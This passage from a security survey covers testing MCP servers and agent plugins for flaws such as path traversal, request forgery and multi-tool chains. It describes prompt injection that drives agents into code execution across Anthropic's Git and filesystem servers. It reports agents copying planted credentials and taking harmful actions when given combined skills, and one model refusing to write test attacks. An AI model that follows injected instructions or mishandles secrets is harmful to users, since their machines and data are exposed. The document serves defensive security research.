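| Show Ben's basket | Ben | Ben's marker | Confirms that Ben's account works |
| Show Ana's basket | Ben | Refusal | Tests whether one customer can read another's data |
| Show Ana's basket | Nobody (no credentials) | Refusal | Tests whether the tool requires a login |

If the third request returns Ana's marker, the server has an authorization flaw. The first two requests are necessary because Ben's request could fail for a reason unrelated to authorization, such as an expired password. For a tool that changes data, the tester should also log in as Ana afterwards and check the basket, since a server may make the change and still return an error.

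The tester can check role permissions with the same method, by calling an administrator's tool from an ordinary account, even if that account's tool list doesn't include it. *MCP Bug Hunting*, a set of personal notes on security testing, describes a platform where an account without permission to view the inbox or contacts could read all of its organization's conversations and contact records through the MCP server.

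Some servers also accept an argument such as `owner` or `requester` as proof of who is calling. *MCP DevSummit Mumbai v1*, a set of conference slides, recommends that servers ignore such fields. The tester can check whether a server does so by sending Ben's credentials with Ana's name in the field. On servers that still use sessions, the tester can also send Ben's credentials with Ana's session ID, because PortSwigger reports that some servers accept the ID as proof of identity. Newer servers have no sessions. Model Context Protocol explains that they carry information between calls in identifiers that the client sends as ordinary arguments. The tester should try each of these identifiers from the wrong account.

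The order of the requests can change the result. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes servers that obtain authorization once, store it and use it for every later caller. Such a server refuses Ben's request if Ana hasn't logged in, but carries it out with Ana's authorization if she has. The tester should therefore try Ben's request both before and after Ana's login, without resetting the server in between.

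The researchers flagged 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) for missing or reused authorization. They relied mainly on static analysis and ran calls only in unclear cases. Those calls tested whether an operation succeeded without a new authorization, not whether a second person could request it. The servers also included local ones, which may have only one user, so 46.4% is not the share that would fail a two-identity test.

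### What only a running system reveals

What an attacker can do with a plugin depends on how it is deployed as well as on its code. If the unchecked version of `read_note` runs under an account that can open only the notes folder, the operating system blocks the attack. The containment version may expose private files if an operator points it at an entire home folder. A tester can discover both by running the plugin with its real settings, but not by reading the handler alone.

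Network exposure can also make a working plugin exploitable. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found a server for managing customer records that its owner had intended for internal use but that was on the public internet without a login. Every tool may have been working as its developer intended, but anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, addresses and phone numbers.

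Software around a handler can also block an attack. Sun, Liu and colleagues had a language model look for missing checks in the official libraries. It flagged a function that appeared to accept requests before the opening handshake, but when they ran the code, an outer layer rejected the early request.

They also sent malformed values to 32 public servers, all of which accepted invalid web addresses in the opening messages. Of the 21 that could process a request for a malformed resource identifier, 15 rejected it. Whether this kind of gap in a library matters can therefore depend on the server.

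### What dynamic testing misses

A test can't find a flaw in a handler it never runs. Ananto and colleagues tested 273 servers containing 3,405 tools, but could exercise only some of those tools. A tester should therefore report which tools returned at least one successful result, because a list of vulnerabilities alone doesn't distinguish secure tools from tools the test couldn't reach.

Some flaws appear only in a particular state. The command injection in mcp-server-text-editor requires a directory with a hostile name, so a test with ordinary directory names won't trigger it. *EVSEFuzz* (2026), which describes a fuzzer for protocol implementations, notes that random messages are very unlikely to reach the deeper states of a protocol. The tester has to create these states deliberately, for example by logging in, adding an item and then starting a payment.

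Missing services can also hide vulnerabilities. If the test environment has no database, the handler may stop with a connection error before it reaches the vulnerable query. A substitute that always returns "success" lets the handler continue but doesn't interpret SQL, so the tester still can't observe an injection. To find such flaws, the tester needs a real database with invented data.

Finally, an attack may succeed without anyone noticing. A tester who checks only the plugin's reply will miss a forged log entry or a private file left in a temporary folder. Kernel monitoring can record both, but someone still has to decide which of the many recorded events should not have happened.

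### The Corvus study of public servers

In July 2026, Padilla ran dynamic tests on MCP servers across the public internet. Four searches that month confirmed 640 working servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them with Corvus, a program with 34 test modules. Thirteen modules examine only a server's description of itself, while the other 21 interact with the server. Padilla left out denial-of-service tests to avoid disrupting the servers.

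The study found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, request forgery and path traversal. Padilla reported all of them to the maintainers. Nineteen were public when the study appeared, so outsiders could not yet check the other 49.

Corvus scores each finding from 0 to 100 by the strength of its evidence. Padilla reviewed every finding that scored at least 70 and, for the most serious ones, ran a separate demonstration attack on the live server. The 68 reports are therefore stronger evidence than the alerts in most static surveys. However, Padilla made all the judgments alone and has not measured how often Corvus raises false alarms or misses flaws. The study's counts by category, such as possible command injection on 38 servers, come from the modules, and Padilla describes them as estimates.

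Another figure, a count of 687 tools that offer shell commands without a login, is based largely on the tools' names and descriptions. It measures how much the servers appear to let strangers do, not how many coding errors they contain.

Two of the published cases show that what a test can establish depends on what the tester chooses to observe. In the first, a server called epwforge had a tool that fetched any web address. Padilla gave it the address of the cloud provider's metadata service. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. The case study concludes that the server could reach the metadata service and that cloud credentials were therefore accessible. The section on ethics concludes only that the server was trying to connect to the address.

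The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion. Padilla did not retrieve any metadata, for ethical reasons. A metadata service normally answers within milliseconds, so a delay of almost 12 seconds could easily mean that the server waited for an answer that never came. The paper is inconsistent about the baseline, describing it once as an unreachable address and once as a harmless request. The maintainer did restrict the tool to approved addresses, which suggests that it had been too permissive. To prove more, an operator could set up a test copy with a harmless internal service that contains a marker, then check whether the tool returns the marker.

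In the second case, Padilla inferred SQL injection from a reply that was much larger than normal. This is better evidence, and the maintainer released a patch, but an unusual search term can also produce a large reply by matching many documents. A stronger test would send two inputs that differ only in an added condition, which is always true in one and always false in the other. If only the first returns extra results, the database has almost certainly interpreted the input as part of the query.

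A static analyzer with suitable rules could find both of these flaws, because each is an ordinary flow from an argument to a dangerous operation. Padilla's claim that source code analysis alone would not reveal them is therefore doubtful. The live tests provided evidence that the flaws existed on servers in use.

The study's most prominent figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to grant a program access to their accounts. Padilla's discussion treats lacking OAuth as having no authentication, but some of the servers used fixed tokens or access keys. In the third search, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credentials.

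The figure is also higher than in a larger sample. Zhou and colleagues found that about 70% of 7,973 live servers lacked OAuth (40.55% had no authentication and 29% used fixed tokens or keys). Padilla's selection of servers probably explains part of the difference. Corvus could not test servers that rejected its first requests, and servers that require OAuth are likely to reject them.

The tested servers are unrepresentative of public servers in other ways. Based on an internet scan, an estimated 21,000-plus public servers existed in May 2026, and many don't last long. Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 had disappeared three days later. Many may have been experiments rather than services people relied on.

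The study is even weaker evidence about plugins in general, because it excludes every local server. Padilla acknowledges that local servers may be the majority, and their different privileges and attack routes may lead to different flaws and consequences. The 68 reports are good evidence that exploitable plugins are running on the public internet, but they don't give a rate that a developer could apply to a particular plugin.

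## Using static alerts to guide dynamic confirmation

A static alert shows a tester where to attack, but the tester has to try the attack on the running plugin to find out whether it works. For the unchecked version of `read_note`, the alert identifies the tool, the argument `name` and the call to `open`, so the tester knows to try the marker files on that argument and put a sensor on that call.

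Testers can use static alerts to choose which of a server's tools and arguments to attack, instead of guessing. Developers then need dynamic tests to find out which alerts are real, since reviewers upheld only about 4% of the sampled alerts in Oliveira and Fiser's sweep.

### What each method finds

The table sorts the flaws discussed so far by the method that usually finds them. Better rules or a better test environment can move a flaw from one row to another.

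| Found by | Typical flaws | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Static testing only | A race between checking a path and opening it; a flaw in a tool that needs an account the tester lacks; a flaw in a branch that runs only in an unusual state | The code shows the flaw, but the test doesn't create the conditions that trigger it |
| Dynamic testing only | A flaw inside a library; a faulty check that the analyzer's rules accept; a server that its operator left open to the internet | The analyzer lacks the code, rule or settings that would reveal the flaw |
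| Both | An argument that goes unchecked into a shell command, a file path or a web request | The flow is visible in the code, and the effect is easy to observe |
| Neither | A missing permission check, if nobody has written down who may do what; harm that requires several tools, if the tester tries each one alone | The tester has no rule that the behavior breaks |

Ananto and colleagues, whose study of 273 MCP servers was described earlier, found only limited overlap between the results of CodeQL and their fuzzer, partly because many CodeQL alerts were unrelated to tool arguments. Neither method flagged 116 of the servers.

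The researchers also ran four other detectors, including a language model that reviewed the code of each server's tools. In about 63% of the servers that other detectors flagged and the fuzzer did not, the server failed to start under the fuzzer, hung, or rejected every input before its main logic ran. One example is a server for the website-management system Sitecore. The fuzzer called all 123 of its tools, but all but one failed at login. The language model flagged seven of those tools, two of them for fetching any address the caller supplies. A tester would need a working Sitecore installation to confirm these flaws.

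Researchers have made similar comparisons on ordinary software. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, extended a 2011 study by Austin and Williams from two health-record systems to three. They compared static tools, automated attack tools, manual tests that followed a written plan, and manual exploration without one. No technique found every type of vulnerability, and the techniques found largely different vulnerabilities. Static analysis found the most coding errors, while planned manual tests found the most design flaws, such as missing authentication.

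In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), Elder, Zahan and colleagues repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They used two static and two dynamic tools, and 62 students did the manual exploration.

| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | More severe ones | Found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|---|
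| Static tools | 823 | 142 | 822 |
| Dynamic tools | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Planned manual tests | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Manual exploration | 185 | 165 | 157 |

Only one of the vulnerabilities the static tools found was also found by another technique. This is partly because the techniques count vulnerabilities differently. The static tools reported 233 functions that did too little to restrict forged requests from other websites, while the dynamic tools reported the application's lack of protection against such requests as a single vulnerability. Static tools list places in the code and dynamic tools list symptoms, so the same weakness can appear in both lists without anyone matching the entries.

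The study also shows that a dynamic tool's alerts can be as unreliable as a static tool's. Reviewers upheld 98% of the static alerts but only 23% of the dynamic ones. One dynamic tool produced 2,484 false reports of path traversal because, although it ran the software, it used a poor rule for recognizing a successful attack. In the earlier study by Austin and colleagues, the static tool was the unreliable one, with at most 26% of its alerts correct on any system.

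These applications are far larger than a typical plugin, so the counts don't apply to plugins. The small overlap is more relevant, because it means that a developer who runs a static and a dynamic tool separately will get two lists of findings and very little confirmation of either. To confirm the static alerts, the developer has to target them with dynamic tests.

### How VIPER-MCP tests an alert

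VIPER-MCP, the system that Sun and colleagues built, does this automatically. Zha and colleagues, by contrast, had people carry out the attacks that their analyzer proposed. VIPER-MCP covers command injection, path traversal and request forgery in servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It works in five steps:

1. **Finding flows.** CodeQL, with rules written for MCP servers, looks for unsanitized flows from a tool's arguments to a list of 367 dangerous functions.
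2. **Binding each alert to a tool.** A second set of queries finds the handler that contains the flow and checks the flow again. If several tools might lead to the same code, the system makes a separate plan for each.
3. **Placing sensors.** The system starts the server with sensors on the dangerous functions named in the alerts. They record which values arrive there.
4. **Trying and revising.** A language model writes a request meant to trigger the flaw. An agent, driven by a model that may be a different one, reads the request and decides which tools to call. Afterwards a model gives the attempt two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether the agent called the intended tool and one for how far the attacker's value traveled toward the dangerous function. The system then revises the part that failed and tries again.
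5. **Grading the result.** Another model places the outcome on a scale that runs from no progress, through the attacker's value reaching the dangerous function, to a visible effect.

Suppose the target is the unchecked `read_note`. If the agent calls another tool, the first score is low. If it calls `read_note` with an ordinary file name, the first score is high, but the sensor on `open` records only a path inside the notes folder, so the second score stays low. When the sensor records a path outside the folder, the attacker's value has reached the dangerous function. The visible effect is the marker's text in the reply.

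This approach suits the kind of flaw most often reported in MCP servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities and found that 81% involved untrusted input flowing into a sensitive operation. That share includes SQL injection and other classes that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover.

VIPER-MCP's dynamic stage never tests a flow that its static stage missed. Ananto and colleagues describe in detail two servers on which their fuzzer found request forgery and path traversal. VIPER-MCP is meant to cover both kinds of vulnerability, but its static stage raised no alert on either server. The static stage may also miss the prefix-check version of `read_note`, because its rules count normalizing a path as a defense against path traversal. A tester should therefore also try some attacks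 that aren't based on an alert.

### Results, ablations and cost

Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 open-source repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, all with a visible effect. By the time of the study, 67 had received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities.

That is one vulnerability for every 376 repositories, but it is a poor estimate of how common such flaws are. The count leaves out flaws that were already public, and the system can confirm a flaw only if the server starts in an isolated environment. When Ananto and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on their 273 servers, all of which could run, it reported confirmed exploits on 11. Even without the four doubtful cases discussed below, that is almost ten times the rate in the large scan.

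Sun and colleagues measured what each part of the system contributes by removing parts one at a time and testing each version on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities.

| Version | Servers where it triggered a vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Full system | 120 of 130 |
| Alerts not bound to tools | 85 |
| Next attempt to revise chosen at random, not by score | 77 |
| One general kind of revision for both types of failure | 86 |

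In the second row of the table, the system still has the static alerts but doesn't know which tool to target, and it confirms flaws in 35 fewer servers than the full system. An alert that gives only a file and a line is much less useful to a dynamic test than one that names the tool. The true losses may be smaller than the table suggests, because the full system originally discovered the flaws in 67 of these servers, so a weaker version could do worse on those servers but not better.

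On a random sample of 500 servers, a complete run took an average of 926 seconds (about 15 minutes), and more than 90% finished within half an hour. The static stage averaged 83 seconds and the dynamic stage 813. At 926 seconds each, all 39,884 repositories would take about 428 days on one machine, while the static stage alone would take 38 days. Calls to language models account for most of the time. Ananto and colleagues counted almost 40,000 calls when they ran VIPER-MCP on 273 servers, or about 146 per server. Their own fuzzer usually needs two calls per tool, both before fuzzing starts.

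A developer with one plugin can easily spare 15 minutes. For a marketplace with thousands, it makes sense to run the static stage on everything and the dynamic stage only on servers with alerts.

### A simpler combination: mcp-sec-audit

Huang and colleagues built mcp-sec-audit around the kernel sensors described earlier, and it also has a static and a dynamic part. The static part searches Python code and tool descriptions for words and patterns that suggest a risky ability, such as `subprocess.run` for running commands. The dynamic part sends hostile arguments to the server's tools while the sensors record the effects. mcp-sec-audit then combines the detected abilities into a risk score and recommends precautions, such as giving the server read-only access to its folders.

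The dynamic half doesn't use the static half's results to choose what to attack, so a hit from one doesn't confirm an alert from the other. Both could flag the containment version of `read_note` for reading files, which is its purpose. In the test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the dynamic half scored both Python servers higher than the static half did (48.5 against 29 out of 100 for one of them), but these scores measure risky abilities, not confirmed flaws.

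This is still useful for deciding how tightly to confine a plugin. It is also quick, since a static scan of a small test program took less than two seconds. But a developer who wants to know which line to fix needs the link between alert and test that VIPER-MCP provides.

### The comparison on 260 servers

Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on the 130 vulnerable servers and 130 benign ones. MCPSafetyScanner uses three cooperating AI agents (Hacker, Auditor and Supervisor) to probe a running server without access to its code. Cisco's scanner, in the configuration tested, used a language model to judge servers by their tool descriptions and other metadata.

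| Scanner | Vulnerable servers missed | Benign servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 10 of 130 (7.7%) | 0 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 of 130 (63.8%) | 56 of 130 (43.1%) |
| Cisco's scanner | 95 of 130 (73.1%) | 32 of 130 (24.6%) |

The test favors VIPER-MCP. Of the vulnerable servers, 67 were its own discoveries. The other 63 came from public vulnerability records, and Sun and colleagues kept only servers that they could run and whose language the system supports. They attribute the ten misses to classes of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover, such as SQL injection. Its own discoveries all belong to classes it does cover, so the ten misses were presumably all among the other 63 servers. The miss rate there would then be 10/63, or 15.9%, about twice the headline figure. With so few servers, a true rate between about 9% and 27% would fit the result.

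The way the benign servers were chosen also makes the absence of false alarms less surprising. They came from the same collection that VIPER-MCP had already scanned, and two security experts had to agree that each was free of exploitable flaws of this type. The experts are very unlikely to have approved a server with a confirmed exploit.

MCPSafetyScanner normally reports on several categories of threat, but Sun and colleagues changed its instructions to get a yes or no, which it was not designed to give. A correct warning about a problem they weren't testing for, such as missing authentication, would have counted as a false alarm. They also found that the scanner often treated ordinary abilities, such as access to files, as evidence of compromise, and that it often failed to reach the vulnerable handler without the code. Any scanner that works without the code could plausibly have both problems,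 although the exact percentages probably depend on how they adapted the tool.

### What an alert means when few servers are vulnerable

Half of the servers in this test were vulnerable. In real use the share is probably much lower, and false alarms then make up a larger part of all alerts. Let π be the share of servers that are vulnerable, s the share of vulnerable servers that a scanner flags, and f the share of benign servers that it flags. The chance that a flagged server is really vulnerable is:

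*πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)*

Nobody knows what share of MCP servers are vulnerable (π), so this example assumes 5%. MCPSafetyScanner's true positive rate (s) is 47/130, or 0.362, and its false positive rate (f) is 56/130, or 0.431. The probability that a server it flags is vulnerable is then 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.409), or about 4%.

VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on the 130 benign servers in the test, but that is too few servers to show that its false alarm rate, f, is zero in general. The chance of seeing no false alarms on 130 benign servers is (1 − f)^130. This chance is still about 5% when f is 2.3%, so the test can't rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. The next table shows what each scanner would report on 1,000 servers, 50 of them vulnerable.

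| Scanner | Correct alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 18 | 409 | 4% |
| Cisco's scanner | 13 | 234 | 5% |
| VIPER-MCP, if f is 2.3% | 46 | 22 | 68% |
| VIPER-MCP, if f is zero | 46 | 0 | 100% |

With 5% of all the servers vulnerable, a server flagged by MCPSafetyScanner would be slightly less likely to be vulnerable than one picked at random, because in the test the scanner flagged a larger share of the benign servers than of the vulnerable ones. Cisco's scanner would do about as well as picking at random. If only 1% of servers were vulnerable, even VIPER-MCP's alerts could be right as little as 29% of the time.

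The rerun by Ananto and colleagues suggests that the pessimistic figure for VIPER-MCP is realistic. Four of the 11 exploits VIPER-MCP confirmed in the rerun were in tools meant to run code supplied by the caller, such as a Python interpreter. In one case, the agent sent a command to print the system's password file to a tool that runs AppleScript, Apple's automation language, and the model judging the result classified this as an exploit. Under Sun and colleagues' own rule, such tools don't count as vulnerable because running supplied code is their purpose. The four false alarms amount to a rate of only 1.5% across 273 servers, but they made up more than a third of the confirmed exploits. Ananto and colleagues were testing a competitor's system, but readers can check the purpose of those four tools for themselves.

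### Calling a handler directly and reaching it through a model

VIPER-MCP sends its attacks through a language model, so it tests the tool's handler together with one particular agent, including that agent's model, instructions and other tools. Ananto and colleagues' fuzzer tests the handler alone by passing hostile values straight to the tool.

A success through the model also shows that at least one agent will deliver the hostile value. A failure is weaker evidence, because models often change suspicious arguments. They may correct a value that looks malformed, remove unusual characters or substitute an ordinary value. The attack then never reaches the handler, so the attempt doesn't show how the handler would have responded.

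Sun and colleagues describe two servers, lanhu-mcp and context-sync, where the agent called the right tool early on but altered the value it passed. The visible effect appeared only in the fifth round for lanhu-mcp and the eighth for context-sync. A tester who stopped after three rounds would have recorded two failures, although both handlers were exploitable.

The rerun by Ananto and colleagues shows that testing a tool through a model can miss real flaws. VIPER-MCP's static stage flagged 48 of the 273 servers. Their fuzzer found reproducible bugs on 36 of those 48, but VIPER-MCP's agent confirmed an exploit on only seven of the 36. Some of the other 29 may have had only bugs that VIPER-MCP doesn't look for, but at least two had a flaw that the static stage had correctly identified. In one of these, directus-mcp, the agent called the tool with an ordinary public web address, which can't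 show whether request forgery is possible. The fuzzer supplied internal addresses and confirmed the flaw.

Sun and colleagues' list of confirmed discoveries also includes a server called directus-mcp, for request forgery. If it is the same server, VIPER-MCP confirmed the flaw in one campaign and missed it in another.

Results also depend on the tester's choice of model. Sun and colleagues tried 25 pairings of five models, in which one model wrote and judged the attacks and one acted as the agent. The system succeeded on between 0 and 88 of 130 vulnerable servers, depending mostly on which model wrote the attacks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to write them, the system succeeded on at most two servers because the model refused. With GPT-5.4 mini, it succeeded on 83 to 88, whichever model acted as the agent. A report that "no attack succeeded" may therefore mean only that the testing model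 refused to write the attacks.

A defense can also stop attacks at the model without changing the handler. Shi and colleagues added security guidance to tool descriptions and had the model reconsider each call before making it. With these changes, only about one of 792 malicious prompts (0.13%) succeeded. This greatly benefits users whose agents apply the defense. But the flaws in the server's code remain, so a caller who contacts a remote server directly, or an agent that ignores the guidance, could still exploit them.

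Ananto and colleagues treat every argument that fits the schema as potentially hostile and leave for later the question of whether a model would pass it on. They do so because nobody can establish that a hostile value would be stopped by every model under every prompt. One reason to test through a model instead is that it keeps developers from spending time on flaws that no attacker can reach, since a hostile value that no model would pass on does no harm in a local server.

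It is better for a developer to call the plugin code directly before testing it through the real agent. A direct call takes little effort, gives a clear result about the code and identifies what to fix. A test through the agent can then help the operator judge how urgent the fix is, and whether the agent's instructions or approval steps offer any protection in the meantime.

### What repeated trials can establish

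One successful attempt proves that an attack is possible, but an attempt made through a model may fail by chance. Ananto and colleagues found that VIPER-MCP's agent made different choices from run to run even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output.

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives such a run a 5% chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. The last column of the table shows what an attacker could do at that success rate.

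| Failures in a row | Success rate that remains plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | up to 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | up to 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | up to 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | up to 0.3% | 26% |

Ten failed attempts therefore provide almost no reassurance against an attacker who can try a hundred times, for example by sending a hundred e-mails to an assistant that reads them all. Even after a thousand failed attempts, a noticeable risk remains.

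The table's figures are also optimistic, because they apply only to the prompt, model and settings tested. Real attackers can rewrite their text after each failure, as VIPER-MCP does, so their chance of success may rise with each attempt. A tester who reports a success rate should also give the number of attempts and the model's version, and say whether the attacks adapted to earlier failures.

Repeating an identical direct call usually adds little, because most handlers do the same thing given the same input and state. Race conditions are an exception, since they depend on timing. Repeating a whole fuzzing campaign is more useful, because the fuzzer tries different inputs each time. Ananto and colleagues ran their campaign three times on the 273 servers and got 436, 428 and 427 possible bugs. Only 342 appeared in all three runs, so about a fifth of each run's findings were missing from at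 least one other run.

Testing for longer also finds more bugs. Of the 253 bugs verified by hand, 22 appeared only in longer runs, after 2 to 70 minutes of testing a tool. Only 34 servers were tested this way, so the others may contain more bugs of this kind.

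## Vulnerabilities that appear only when tools are combined

The tests described so far attack one handler at a time, but a model often calls several tools in a row. In a tool chain, one call's output or side effect makes a later call possible or harmful. Even if every tool in a chain passes its own security tests, an attacker may still cause a forbidden effect by calling the tools in the right order.

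### Writing a file, then running it

Zha and colleagues' main example is a server with two tools. `write_file` saves text to a file. `execute_command` runs shell commands but blocks any that contain certain words, such as the command for deleting files. It checks only the text of the command, not the contents of any file the command runs. An attacker can therefore use `write_file` to save a forbidden operation as a script, then use `execute_command` to run the script by name.

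| Calls, starting from a clean copy of the server | Result |
|---|---|
| `execute_command` with the forbidden operation | Refusal |
| `write_file` with a script that contains the operation | A new file, but nothing runs |
| `execute_command` with the script's name | An error, because the script doesn't exist |
| `write_file`, then `execute_command` with the script's name | The forbidden operation runs |

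The security property defined earlier covers this case because it applies to every reachable state, including those that `write_file` can create by adding the script. But the dynamic tests described earlier restore a clean copy after each call, so they never make a call in that state. To test chains, the tester has to reset the server after each sequence of calls instead.

A list of forbidden words is a poor defense, so it is reasonable to fix the flaw in `execute_command`. But testing `execute_command` with forbidden words would not have revealed the problem. As with any shell tool, the chain counts as a vulnerability only because the developer promised a limit.

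### Why a call graph does not show the chain

Many static analyzers rely on a call graph, which has an edge from each function to the functions it calls. Neither of these two handlers calls the other, so the graph has no edge between them, even if the analyzer has all the source code. The model or user chooses the order of the calls at run time, and the script passes from one tool to the other through the disk. In other chains, the connection is a database record, a browser session or the conversation itself.

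Trying every combination is not practical either. A server with n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different tools, so 20 tools make 380 pairs. Order matters because a script has to be written before it can be run. For the same 20 tools, there are 6,840 ordered sequences of three different tools and 116,280 of four. With only ten test inputs per tool, testing every four-tool sequence would take more than a billion runs.

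### How SCAN-MCP searches for chains

SCAN-MCP, a system by Zha and colleagues, predicts which tools could affect each other and tests only the promising sequences. A language model first reads each handler's code and summarizes the tool's purpose, its untrusted inputs and its security-relevant effects. For `write_file`, the untrusted input is text from the caller and the effect is a new file.

The model then checks every ordered pair of tools, A and B, and links A to B if A's output or side effect could feed into B, or if A could create a condition that B needs to run. At this stage the model receives only the tools' names and summaries, which keeps the cost low. At the rates measured on a server with 22 tools, 380 pairs would take less than three minutes and cost about 16 cents.

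Ordinary program code then joins the links into paths. It keeps a path only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The first tool accepts untrusted input.
- The last tool can harm the server or expose something to the network.
- Data flows across at least one link.
- The path has at most four tools and uses none of them twice.

For each remaining path, the model reads the handlers' code, writes a sequence of calls and predicts a visible effect. A person can then make the calls in an isolated virtual machine to see whether the effect occurs.

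### Results on 100 servers

SCAN-MCP reported 20 tool chains in the random sample of 100 servers. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 of them, spread over nine servers. Of the 20 reported chains, 11 had two tools, six had three and three had four.

To check whether the earlier calls were necessary, they returned to the same clean state for each confirmed chain and called only the last tool, with ordinary, repeated and encoded inputs. None of the 19 effects occurred. This is good evidence that the flaws depend on the combination, though an input they didn't try might still cause one of the effects directly. Among the other scanners tested on these servers, only the language model working alone found any chains. It found six, all of which SCAN-MCP had also found.

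Another case involves the browser-control server mentioned earlier, whose developers at first considered the report out of scope. One of its tools opens a web page, another clicks on the page and a third uploads a file. In the sandbox, the three together sent a private local file to a page the attacker controlled. The first two appear to affect only the browser, and the upload tool needs a page to send the file to. The developers fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handles file paths, so breaking a chain may require changing only one tool.

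Nine servers in 100 is probably an underestimate, because SCAN-MCP misses some chains. It misses them partly because its filters require evidence from the code for each proposed flow. The table shows what happened when Zha and colleagues removed parts of the system.

| Version | Tool-chain reports confirmed | Single-tool reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 19 of 20 | 105 of 130 |
| Without the filters | 27 of 96 | 141 of 423 |
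| Without extracting each handler's code | No reports | 46 of 215 |
| Without links between tools | No reports | 105 of 130 |

The filters raised the share of reports that were confirmed from 32% to 83%, but they also hid 44 real flaws, eight of which were tool chains. Someone would have had to check 76 more chain reports to recover those eight. That is too much work for a survey of thousands of servers, but it may be worthwhile for a single server with access to sensitive data.

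SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports on the full collection of servers, almost all of them unconfirmed, and 8,422 of these describe tool chains. The 95% success rate in the sample can't be applied to these chain reports. The sample had only 20 chain reports, so a true rate as low as 75% would fit the result. Servers with 50 or more tools also account for 31% of the chain reports in the full collection but none in the sample. Many reports may describe the same defect, and counting those with the same final tool and type of flaw only once reduces the 8,422 chain reports to 6,848.

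### Getting an agent to follow a chain

Zha and colleagues called the tools directly, but in a deployed agent, the model has to make the calls in the right order and pass the right values between them. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools. Its system starts from tools that can perform a dangerous operation and works backward to tools that could supply their input, which produced 2,388 candidate chains.

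The system then writes a prompt that asks the agent to carry out the chain, compares the agent's calls with the intended ones and revises the prompt where they differ. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the whole chain in 27% of runs with the first prompts and 95% with the revised ones.

ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 (83%) required more than one tool. In SCAN-MCP's sample, only 19 of 124 confirmed findings (15%) did. The number of tools probably explains much of the difference, since the agent applications ChainFuzzer tested had an average of 50 tools and the servers in SCAN-MCP's sample had an average of fewer than eight. The standards of proof also differ. For command injection, which makes up a third of ChainFuzzer's findings, the attacker's text only had to influence what reached a function that runs commands. Some of these agents may be meant to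 run commands that the user supplies.

The choice of model can matter more than the prompt. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of skills (packaged procedures that an agent can use). One skill could find a target, such as a file or device, and the other could act on it. On average, agents took the harmful action in at most 1.4% of runs when they had only one of the skills, and in 33.6% when they had both and an ordinary task description. The rate with both skills ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

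### Chains across separate servers

SCAN-MCP looks for chains only within a single server, but users often connect several servers to one host. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) attributes the danger to hosts that don't isolate tools from one another or limit each tool's privileges. A server's developer can't test every combination because users choose which other servers to install.

*How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, describes an attack that combines two of Anthropic's own servers. The Git server could create a repository in any folder, not just the one its user had configured. Git can run commands named in a repository's settings, and the filesystem server could write those settings. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to run code on the user's machine through the two servers.

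Cyata first reported the Git server's missing folder checks in June 2025, and the report was closed as "informative" a day later. After Cyata sent a second report, which included the code execution and another flaw, Anthropic reopened the first and fixed the problems in December. A test of the Git server alone could find the missing checks, but only a test with both servers could show that they led to code execution.

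Planted markers, like those used to test `read_note`, can show how data moves between servers. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) connected agents to eight servers, including a database, a browser and a file system. They planted fake passwords and access keys, then searched the agents' later calls for them. There was no attacker, and many tasks, such as writing a summary or a script, didn't require the credentials. The agents still copied credentials in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs on those tasks, depending on the model.

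These figures measure careless handling of secrets more than exploitable flaws. They include secrets copied between folders on the same server, but they miss secrets that the agent has encoded or reworded, because the search matches only exact text. The best prompt telling agents to protect credentials reduced the rate to 0.3% for one model, but the effect varied between models.

### Chains that a search by pairs can miss

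SCAN-MCP's search is limited to four tools, with no repeats, so it can't produce some known attacks. One of Cyata's attacks on the Git server, for example, deletes a file through six calls to five different tools.

Checking every pair of tools is also not enough to clear a larger set. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tools that may each run only in certain parts of a network. The first may run in zones A and B, the second in B and C, and the third in A and C. Any two of the tools share a zone, but no zone allows all three, so if the policy requires a shared zone, every pair passes and the full set fails.

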